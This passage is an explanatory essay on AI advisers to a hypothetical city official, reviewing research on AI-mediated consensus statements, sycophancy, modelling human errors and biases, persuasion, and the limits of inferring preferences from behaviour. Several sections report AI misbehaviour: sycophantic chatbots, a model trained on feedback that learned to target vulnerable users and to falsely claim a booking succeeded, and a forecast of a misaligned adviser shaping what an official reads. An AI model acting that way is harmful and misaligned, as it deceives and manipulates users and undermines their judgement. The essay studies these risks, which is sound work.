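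To test the system, the researchers recruited 75 groups and made one member of each a mediator, who was trained and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would outperform an experienced one. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two thirds of the time.

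The process also changed some people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not grow among participants who only read and rated each other's opinions. Minorities kept some influence over the text. In initially divided groups, the minority averaged 29% of members, and the researchers estimated that its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own views still tended to move towards the majority.

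A statement that everyone endorses can leave out their reasons. Ruth and Tom might both accept "the council should not build the barrier as planned", but someone who read only that sentence would not know whether to commission a survey or a cheaper design. A good group statement could include both reasons, and Tessler and colleagues say that their statements can describe a range of opinions. But the system selects for endorsement, so it will keep the reasons only if people prefer statements that include them. It also does not check facts, so if Ruth's estimate is wrong, the statement may include her error.

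*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, members of the original team discuss other problems. They think no model is likely to predict people's preferences perfectly, and point out that the simulated election is unfair if its predictions are less accurate for some participants, such as those who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and asking them for more information when a prediction is uncertain. They also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

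*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks possible group statements and sometimes proposes one.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they interviewed the user about the topic first. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was 0.745 for opinions based on notes and 0.649 for those based on interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes were associated with slightly more similar opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the pattern resembles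 the narrow spread of answers from digital twins. If Ruth's and Tom's agents both wrote the language model's default opinion, the discussion would show less disagreement than the council has.

Users could correct their agents but rarely did. Only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. The site had no way of detecting whether they did so because their agents had misrepresented them or because they had changed their minds.

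### When the adviser disagrees with the advisee

An adviser may also disagree with the person it advises. If it knows that the official leans against the barrier, it can raise considerations she has overlooked, or tell her what she would like to hear. Researchers call a system sycophantic when it shades its answers towards what the user already thinks or wants to hear, and many worry that sycophancy drives people to extremes.

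In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger, or how likely it was that a marble came from a particular bag. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either an ordinary prompt or instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

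The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, about a fifth. With the more sycophantic prompt, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, 82% expected it to widen the gap.

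This is probably because even slanted advice contained useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, participants made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and decisions converged more when the chatbot gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. But decisions converged about as much on tasks without a correct answer. A chatbot helps Ruth if it moves her towards a sound flood estimate, but it is much less clear that it helps Tom by moving him towards the average view of what schools are worth.

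Sycophancy also affected how sure people felt. On tasks without a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised confidence by 0.13 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one raised it by 0.20, though it had little effect on either side's average decisions. An official might therefore leave such a conversation with the same opinion and less willingness to reconsider it.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic.

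Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model of how sycophantic advice can still bring people together. Each user begins with an estimate μ of some unknown quantity. The chatbot's evidence points to a value s, but it shades its message m towards the user's leaning:

m = s + βd

Here β is the amount of sycophancy, and d is +1 for a user who leans towards a higher value and −1 for one who leans towards a lower value. A user who expects sycophancy of β̂ corrects the message by that amount, then averages the result with her own estimate, giving the advice a weight of w:

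final estimate = (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̂d)

For two users with opposite leanings, the advice therefore changes the gap between their estimates by

w × [2(β − β̂) − original gap]

If both users correctly estimate the chatbot's sycophancy, β − β̂ is zero and the gap shrinks by the fraction w, however sycophantic the chatbot is. If they underestimate it, the gap shrinks less.

Suppose that Ruth puts the chance of a severe flood at 10%, while a supporter of the barrier puts it at 50%. The adviser's evidence points to 30%, but the adviser shades the figure ten points toward each person's view, telling Ruth 20% and the supporter 40%. Each gives equal weight to the advice and their own estimate. If they both know about the shading, they work out the 30% figure and end up at 20% and 40%, which halves the gap between them. If they take the advice at face value, they end up at 15% and 45%. If the adviser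 shaded by twenty points and they still took the advice at face value, they would hear their own figures repeated and the gap would not change, and any more shading would widen it.

Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.29 standard deviations after the ordinary chat, while the rest converged by only 0.07. The model could explain this difference if less frequent users don't expect sycophancy. Alternatively, they may give AI advice less weight, which would better explain why making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced convergence by 0.24 among frequent users and by only 0.05 among the others. If both groups gave the advice equal weight, the model would predict the same reduction in each. The estimated reductions are imprecise, though.

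The experiment also covered only short conversations, mostly about decisions that had little to do with a person's identity. Conlon and Schwardmann cite more worrying effects in other research. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking to an AI system prompted to be sycophantic than to one prompted to be the opposite. An official who has campaigned against the barrier for years might respond more like those participants than like someone guessing which bag a marble came from.

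Members of a council can protect themselves in a way a lone user cannot, by comparing what the adviser told them. In the example, Ruth and the supporter could average their figures of 20% and 40% to recover the 30%, without knowing how much the adviser had shaded either one. The average is exact only if the adviser shaded both figures by the same amount, but even a rough comparison would show that it had given them different answers to the same question.

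## Can an adviser learn a person's weaknesses, and what does it do with them?

An adviser that shades its figures to suit each council member only needs to know which way each of them leans. To correct or exploit a member's mistakes, it has to know what kinds she makes. The Boltzmann rule is little help because it treats errors as random. If a member forgets figures between meetings, or stops reading reports after page ten, her errors follow a pattern that an adviser could learn.

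### Errors that make sense to the person making them

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski argue that many apparent errors are sensible choices based on false beliefs. For example, someone who has lost her phone may search several unlikely places because she misremembers where she last had it. Her search makes sense given what she remembers, even though it looks irrational to an observer who knows where the phone is.

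In their model, the user stores what she sees, but her memory corrupts some of it at every step. She forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to what is left, and usually takes the action that would be best for her if those beliefs were true. A single number, θ, sets how fast she forgets, and the adviser has to estimate it from her actions.

Zhu and his colleagues tested this with simulated users in a T-shaped maze. The user starts in a corridor above a room that contains an object, such as a ball. She has to look at the object and then walk to the arm of the T that holds a matching one. At every step, she forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ.

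A user with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct arm. When θ was 0.4, the user looked several times before leaving. This helped because she had only a 0.6³, or about 22%, chance of remembering a single sighting after three steps, but about a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three. When θ was 0.7, she set off, forgot what she had seen and went back to check. When θ was 1, she picked an arm at random without looking, which saved time because she would have forgotten the object immediately.

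To estimate θ, the program begins with eleven equally probable values between 0 and 1. For each value, it keeps many guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every action, it updates these guesses, works out what a user with those memories would believe, and uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each value of θ. This method, called nested particle filtering, estimates the user's forgetfulness and current beliefs together. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. In one run, the program took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with those two values often act alike.

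The simulated users forgot in exactly the way the program assumed, and the program had the layout of the maze. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. Zhu and his co-authors accept that their account of memory is probably too simple for real people, but it still gives an adviser a useful hypothesis. If the official asks for the same flood figure at three meetings in a row, she may distrust it, or she may have forgotten it and need only a one-line reminder.

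### How far ahead a person thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates how long a person thinks before acting. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an error depends on how much worse the chosen action is, but not on how hard the better one was to find. The paper describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She walks to the orange star when the route is easy to work out, but settles for the blue one when it is hard, even if that route isn't any longer. If she can only look a few moves ahead, both choices make sense, and a hint about the first turn would be enough to help her.

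The method represents thinking as a search that can stop at any time and give its best answer so far. The program runs the search once, records which action it would have chosen if it had stopped after each step, and finds the stopping points that best match what people did. It can estimate these "inference budgets" at the same time as people's goals.

With artificial maze-walkers, the method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The improvement was much smaller with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for a network that imitated human moves without looking ahead, and about 43.8% for the best existing method. The estimated budgets were still plausible, because they were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games. In another game, speakers described one of three colours so that a listener could pick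 it out. The weakest pairs seemed to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. Jacob and colleagues estimated budgets for groups of players, so they did not show that the method can measure an individual's budget.

Suppose the official reads the report for eleven minutes, and the barrier's cost is on page one while the damage it would prevent is on page ninety. She may vote against the barrier because she never reached the second figure. An adviser that attributed the vote to her values would discuss schools with her instead of putting the two figures side by side.

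### Predicting mistakes without explaining them

Chess also produced the best-known models of human error, because websites hold records of millions of games by players of every standard. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a person will play, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. McIlroy-Young's team trained separate versions on players with different ratings, from 1100 to 1900 (stronger players have higher ratings). Each version was best at predicting players near its own level. The least accurate combination, the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, was still right 46% of the time, which equalled the best result at any level for Stockfish or Leela, two very strong conventional programs.

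Looking ahead made Maia's predictions worse, although Jacob and colleagues later found that looking ahead helped in their chess model. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that uses both players' ratings. Like the earlier models, it was less accurate the worse the move was. Players try to avoid mistakes, so their good moves are more predictable than their bad ones. An adviser may likewise be better at predicting what the official will get right than which error she will make.

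*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not model the thinking behind a move. It does include a network that identifies blunders. With a similar network, an adviser could learn that people in the official's position often go wrong, which is a good reason to suggest a pause. It would not learn whether she needs a reminder, a simpler table or more time. Chess players also share a known goal and leave thousands of moves on record, whereas an official might vote on a few large projects a year.

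### Biased choices in conversation

Advice usually takes place in conversation. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether language models could predict biased choices in that setting. They had 1,648 people answer a chatbot's questions about a topic such as music and then make a choice adapted from earlier research. Some choices tested framing, the tendency to decide differently when the same options are described differently. Others tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the option presented as the current one.

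Some participants had an opening conversation of simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details. The harder conversation strengthened the framing effect in two of the three problems that tested it, but did not affect status quo bias. In a choice between two risky plans, the size of the framing effect rose from 0.21 to 0.73. If participants were split about evenly between the plans, changing the description would have shifted choices by about 10 percentage points after the easy conversation and 36 after the hard one.

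GPT-4.1 then received each participant's demographics, with or without the earlier conversation, and predicted the choice.

| Choice | Accuracy without the conversation | Accuracy with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Two risky plans | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurants, with distance in miles or minutes | 48% | 48% |
| Public transport or a car | 47% | 63% |
| Dividing a budget | 72% | 72% |
| An investment | 62% | 76% |
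| A job at one of two colleges | 56% | 53% |

The conversation considerably improved predictions of two of the choices. But accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text. The model apparently relied on the chatbot's side of the conversation, which showed what kind of situation the person was in, and used almost nothing the person had said. An adviser that worked this way might be able to predict that people in general are easily swayed after a tiring discussion, but not whether the official is.

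GPT-4.1 also exaggerated some biases. In the choice between risky plans, its framing effects under the plainest instructions were 1.77 and 2.45, compared with 0.21 and 0.73 for people. When Pilli and Nallur told it to be highly susceptible to bias, it showed biases even where people had not. GPT-5, though newer, did worse under the plainest instructions, matching the presence or absence of a human bias in 4 of 12 cases, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1.

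### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found the opposite error. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. Suppose someone can take $45 or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a person who always maximises expected value will take it, but many people prefer the certain $45.

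When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those value-maximising choices. The predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61, so they were useful but much too rational. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and no closer to what people chose. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational than its predictions for people and closer to what people chose.

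In a second experiment, the models saw which sweets someone had chosen and judged how strongly each choice showed a liking for a particular one. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. This could make the error hard to notice. If an adviser wrongly explains a colleague's no vote by assuming the colleague chose rationally, the official may find the explanation sensible because she makes the same assumption.

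The models Liu and colleagues tested are several generations old. Newer ones often make the same error, though how badly depends on the model and the task. The digital twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* were more likely than real people to choose what they watched online to influence later recommendations. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same public dataset and tested whether they reproduced 16 experimental effects, most of them well-known biases. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11, while Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5. In one vaccine scenario, people typically refuse the vaccine about 45% of the time, but twins on five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

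In the most recent study, *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues gave models profiles based on 473 adults, including how inclined each person was to stop and reflect, then asked them questions with a tempting wrong answer. One question was how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Every simulated person on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks, no matter how unreflective the profile. On three other models, between 49% and 85% of the simulated people did, compared with under 10% of the real participants.

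Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to matching people. It gave the tempting answer about as often as they did on an established test, but 16 percentage points less often on a new one. The models were much better at reproducing what people say about themselves in questionnaires. A model could therefore describe the official as someone who rarely stops to reflect and still predict that she would spot the flaw in a misleading table.

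An adviser that is easily swayed itself may still be wrong about what sways the official. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between cheaper and better versions of a product. Like people, the models preferred the better version more often when the purchase sounded like a treat. But they became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as a leading theory of human choice predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and context.

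An adviser that expects too much rationality will also misread what people do. Suppose the official, like Tom, accepts the engineers' figure of 30% and expects the $50 million barrier to save $60 million. If she votes against the barrier, an adviser that assumes she maximises expected value will conclude that she probably doubts the 30% or cares about something other than money. But when a loss is moderately likely, people often gamble on avoiding it instead of accepting a smaller, certain one. She may believe the engineers and still prefer to take the chance.

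### Helping with a weakness, or using it

Once an adviser has identified a person's weakness, it can tailor its help. Zhu and his colleagues built an assistant that could remind the simulated users in their maze what they had seen, for a small penalty, or tell them where to go, for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, to give many more reminders to moderately forgetful users, and to tell those who would immediately forget a reminder where to go. It usually stepped in near the end of the maze, just before the user had to choose an arm.

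The flood adviser could do much the same. It could repeat a figure that the official has probably forgotten, or warn her that she is judging the risk by a few dry years. It could describe both the damage the barrier would prevent and the damage that would remain, so that her decision doesn't depend on the wording. After an hour on budget tables, it could suggest that she decide tomorrow.

An adviser trying to win her vote would need the same knowledge. It could leave out the forgotten figure if that figure didn't help the case for the barrier, use whichever description was more likely to persuade her, and ask for a decision at the end of the hour.

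Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) that a machine could learn to exploit people's weaknesses. They trained a neural network to imitate how people had played simple games, then trained a second system against the imitation before testing it on real people. In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and the system decided in advance which option would give a reward on each turn. It had to give both options the same number of rewards while trying to make people favour one of them, the target. It learned to place the other option's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it, and participants picked the target about 70% of the time. In another game, it ordered the symbols so that people made about a quarter more errors.

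These were artificial games with small stakes, and the researchers had given the system its manipulative goal. The system used no language. It succeeded because it had an accurate model of how people learn from rewards and controlled what they saw.

### When training finds the vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a language model could learn to exploit users without anyone asking it to. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, to earn positive feedback from simulated users. Some users told the model, which was acting as a therapy chatbot, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Others approved of sound advice.

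When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving the rest appropriate advice. This earned it the most approval, because giving everyone harmful answers would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The descriptions of the 2% usually contained clues that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when the researchers left those clues out.

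Such behaviour is easy to miss because it barely changes an average over all users. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with another language model often worked better, but it could also make the manipulation subtler. In one setting, the chatbot learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. After filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

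Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, so they did not measure how often real people reward harmful advice. OpenAI later used similar training in a real product, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users, so the episode supports the general concern about training on user feedback more than the finding about targeting.

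Suppose a company trains the flood adviser on officials' ratings. Most officials may mark it down for flattery. But if this official rates it highly whenever it agrees with her, and it can recognise people like her, training could teach it to flatter only them. The flattery would not show up in the company's average satisfaction score, which would still be high.

### Does personalisation make AI more persuasive?

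An early experiment suggested that personal information makes an AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters received facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of moving an opponent towards its side were about 81% higher than those of a human debater without it. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was not statistically significant.

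Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Personalisation changed people's attitudes by less than one percentage point on average. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed to use an effective strategy. The most effective approach was to supply a lot of factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

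The larger study is the better guide to typical political conversations, but it doesn't rule out that knowing a person can matter. Demographics and a stated opinion make a crude model of a person, as the results for digital twins showed, and neither study measured what happens when an adviser knows that someone forgets figures or decides badly when tired. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 did much better when it could see what its targets knew and valued. Personalisation may therefore matter more when the information is more relevant to the decision, though the evidence for this in real conversations is still weak.

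### Could a powerful adviser persuade people of almost anything?

Some forecasts go much further, predicting that powerful misaligned advisers, meaning very capable systems whose aims conflict with ours, would be extremely persuasive. The argument depends more on trust than on eloquence. An official who has once lost money by overruling an adviser that is usually right will hesitate to do so again. The adviser also summarises her reports, sorts her messages and helps her staff write their memos. If it wanted her to distrust the chief engineer, she might hear the same accusation from several people without realising that they all got it from the adviser. If she asked for the engineer's defence, it could give her a weak one. It would also need to succeed only occasionally, on decisions that mattered to it, while she would have to be careful all the time.

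Governments already rely on human advisers with their own agendas, and democracies have coped, even though technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own fields and politicians trust them too much or too little. This is reassuring about an AI system that plays a similar part. It is much less reassuring about one that does most of a politician's thinking for her, because human experts rarely influence everything she reads, and she usually does much of the thinking herself.

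Critics also object to the word "persuasion". They argue that if people accept an adviser's claims because it is far more competent than they are, the problem is how to make the adviser trustworthy, and teaching people to resist clever arguments will not solve it. This seems right. It also means that the modest effect of personalisation in political experiments is not strong evidence against the forecast, because the participants chatted with a model for a few minutes and had not spent a year learning to depend on it.

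Competing AI systems might expose each other's lies, but they may have no access to the relevant conversations, or may have reasons to cooperate with each other. Companies could also help by restricting what their models say about the most sensitive questions. Nobody has tested the forecast directly, because it concerns systems more capable than today's and assumes that they are misaligned. The official could still take a simple precaution now by getting some of her information from people who did not use the same adviser to prepare it.

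### The European Union's ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

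The ban covers distortion that is either the system's objective or its effect. This matters in cases like the one Williams and colleagues simulated, where training produced behaviour nobody had requested. If a therapy chatbot exploited people's mental disabilities and encouraged them to harm themselves, its maker could not escape the ban just by showing that it had not intended this.

However, the list of vulnerabilities does not include ordinary forgetfulness, haste or a dislike of certain losses, so an adviser that waited until the official was tired before asking for her vote would probably not break this rule. A neighbouring provision bans the use of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques against anyone, but it also requires significant harm. If the adviser manoeuvred her into voting for a barrier that was merely poor value for money, neither provision would clearly apply.

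## Why does behaviour not settle what a person believes or wants?

An adviser has to distinguish a person's weaknesses from her wants before it can help with the weaknesses. If the official misjudges the flood risk, a survey might help her, but if she would rather spend the money on schools, an adviser that tries to correct her is working against her. Watching her for longer may not show which is true, because some explanations fit everything a person does equally well. An explanation is identifiable only if enough evidence of the available kind could single it out.

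### Three explanations of the same votes

Suppose the adviser has seen the official vote on dozens of flood projects and has found a rule that predicts every vote. She supports a project only if it would prevent damage worth more than ten times its cost in a severe flood. The $50 million barrier would prevent $200 million of damage, only four times its cost, so the rule predicts that she will vote no. At least three explanations fit this rule.

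| What she wants | Her estimate of the chance of a severe flood | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Money for schools, where she thinks a dollar does as much good as preventing $3 of flood damage | 30%, like the engineers | She picks the option that serves her wants best |
| The smallest possible loss to the city | 10% | She picks the option that serves her wants best |
| The largest possible loss to the city, from floods or from wasted money | 10% | She picks the option that serves her wants worst |

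Officials with different beliefs and wants can all vote against the same $50 million barrier. One expects it to prevent $60 million of damage, but values spending the $50 million on schools at $150 million. Another doubts the risk and expects the barrier to prevent only $20 million of damage. A third expects the city to lose $50 million with the barrier and $20 million without it. She wants the larger loss, but votes against the barrier because she always acts against her wants.

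If D is the damage a project would prevent and C is the project's cost, the first explanation predicts a yes vote when 0.3D > 3C, and the other two predict one when 0.1D > C. Both conditions simplify to D > 10C, so all three explanations predict the same vote on every possible project.

Seeing how an official responds to new evidence might help separate the two explanations. As with Ruth and Tom, a new survey could change the vote of an official who doubted the risk, but not the vote of one who wanted the money for schools. However, this test assumes that the new evidence changes only beliefs. Photographs of flooded homes might make an official care more about flood damage and less about schools, and she would then change her vote without changing her estimate of the risk.

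### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, states what she wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, is the process that turns those wants into behaviour, with all its biases and false beliefs. Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation, so

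p(R) = π

They then assume, unrealistically, that the observer already knows π perfectly. It can predict whatever she will do, so watching her can't teach it anything more. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Being able to predict her perfectly therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

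Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best choice unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's preferences stay the same. Other ambiguities disappear if an observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain no matter how many environments the observer sees, because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

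An adviser that had to act on such evidence could do a lot of harm. Regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that if every reward function remains possible, no way of acting can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. Suppose an adviser must cast the official's vote without knowing which of two outcomes she values at 1 and which at −1. A wrong vote gives her a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives her an average regret of 1, and any other method risks a higher average.

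### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists also face data that fit endless theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it by measuring the length of the shortest computer program that can output a description of the planner and the reward function, a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. They find three "degenerate" pairs that are very simple but useless:

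- **(p_π, 0):** The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour regardless.
- **(p_g, R_π):** The reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else. Her planner is "greedy", meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **(−p_g, −R_π):** The reward function gives −1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

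These pairs are simple because they need little more than the policy itself. Any pair that fits her behaviour can generate the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. The shortest program for the policy therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for a fitting pair. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes only a few more lines, so

complexity of a degenerate pair ≤ complexity of the simplest fitting pair + c

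where c is a small constant.

An adviser that accepted the greedy pair would believe that the official wants only to vote exactly as she does. It would therefore conclude that she never makes mistakes, and would have no reason to show her a survey.

Adding a rule against these three pairs would still leave the reversed pair. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does what p would do with the opposite wants, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals then cancel:

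−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If a sensible pair (p, R) explains the official's behaviour, where R is what the official wants and p is how the official chooses actions given those wants, then (−p, −R), which reverses both, explains it equally well and is about as simple. For example, an official who wants the smallest flood loss and chooses the best action for that goal behaves the same as one who wants the largest loss and chooses the worst action for that goal. If the first description is correct, an adviser that accepted the second would try to get the city flooded.

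Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "reasonable".

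Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs among the simplest, though for the two greedy pairs this depends on an extra assumption about how the planner reads the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

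### How strong is the argument?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which a single character stands for the official's true planner and reward function, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, which can briefly express basic operations such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

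Critics have also disputed the claim that the true pair is more complex. People seem to have wants and ways of pursuing them, so the shortest program for their behaviour might work by representing both. Every degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus a few extra lines, making the true pair the simplest. Under a standard way of converting length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a degenerate pair ten bits longer than the true one would be about a thousand times less likely. The critics add that physicists face a similar problem, because a "law" that listed everything that ever happens would fit all their data, yet they still use simplicity to find laws.

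Defenders reply that a program can generate someone's behaviour without recording which parts of it are mistakes, but that a reasonable pair must also record this. Neither side has proved its case about the degenerate pairs. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because "wants the smallest loss and picks the best option" is about as long as "wants the largest loss and picks the worst option". Which is shorter may depend on accidental features of the language used to describe them.

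The argument also applies only to evidence from behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from her cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, but only if we knew what the parts of the code represented. An adviser would need similar knowledge of the official's brain, which no adviser has.

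### Can the official just say what she wants?

In practice, the adviser would ask her what she wants. But her answer is also behaviour, and a planner can produce any behaviour. An official who wants floods and always acts against her wants might also say that she wants the money for schools. Her answer is evidence about her wants only if the adviser assumes that people usually mean what they say.

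Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Behaviour alone can't support these judgements, so the two researchers infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational. For example, most of us would call it a mistake to pay more for wine because of a social security number, but not to pay more for chocolate because it tastes better. We also don't need a formal theory to doubt that a city official secretly wants floods. A chatbot trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions.

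However, people only partly share the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, participants disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that people and language models both tend to infer others' preferences as if everyone chose rationally, which people often don't.

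Common assumptions are therefore much more useful for ruling out the idea that an official likes floods than for deciding whether she doubts the risk or would rather spend the money on schools. The last two explanations are both ordinary, so the adviser needs evidence about this particular official, such as her answer to a direct question, to choose between them.

### Radical interpretation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "rabbit parts that are still attached", because whenever one is present, so is the other. The linguist could ask more questions, but would have to translate those too, and could adjust the rest of the translation to suit either meaning. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate.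 According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this means there can never be a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the official as having a true reward function that behaviour does not reveal. But on Quine's view, there may be no further fact to reveal, so even an ideal adviser could find only a range of equally good interpretations.

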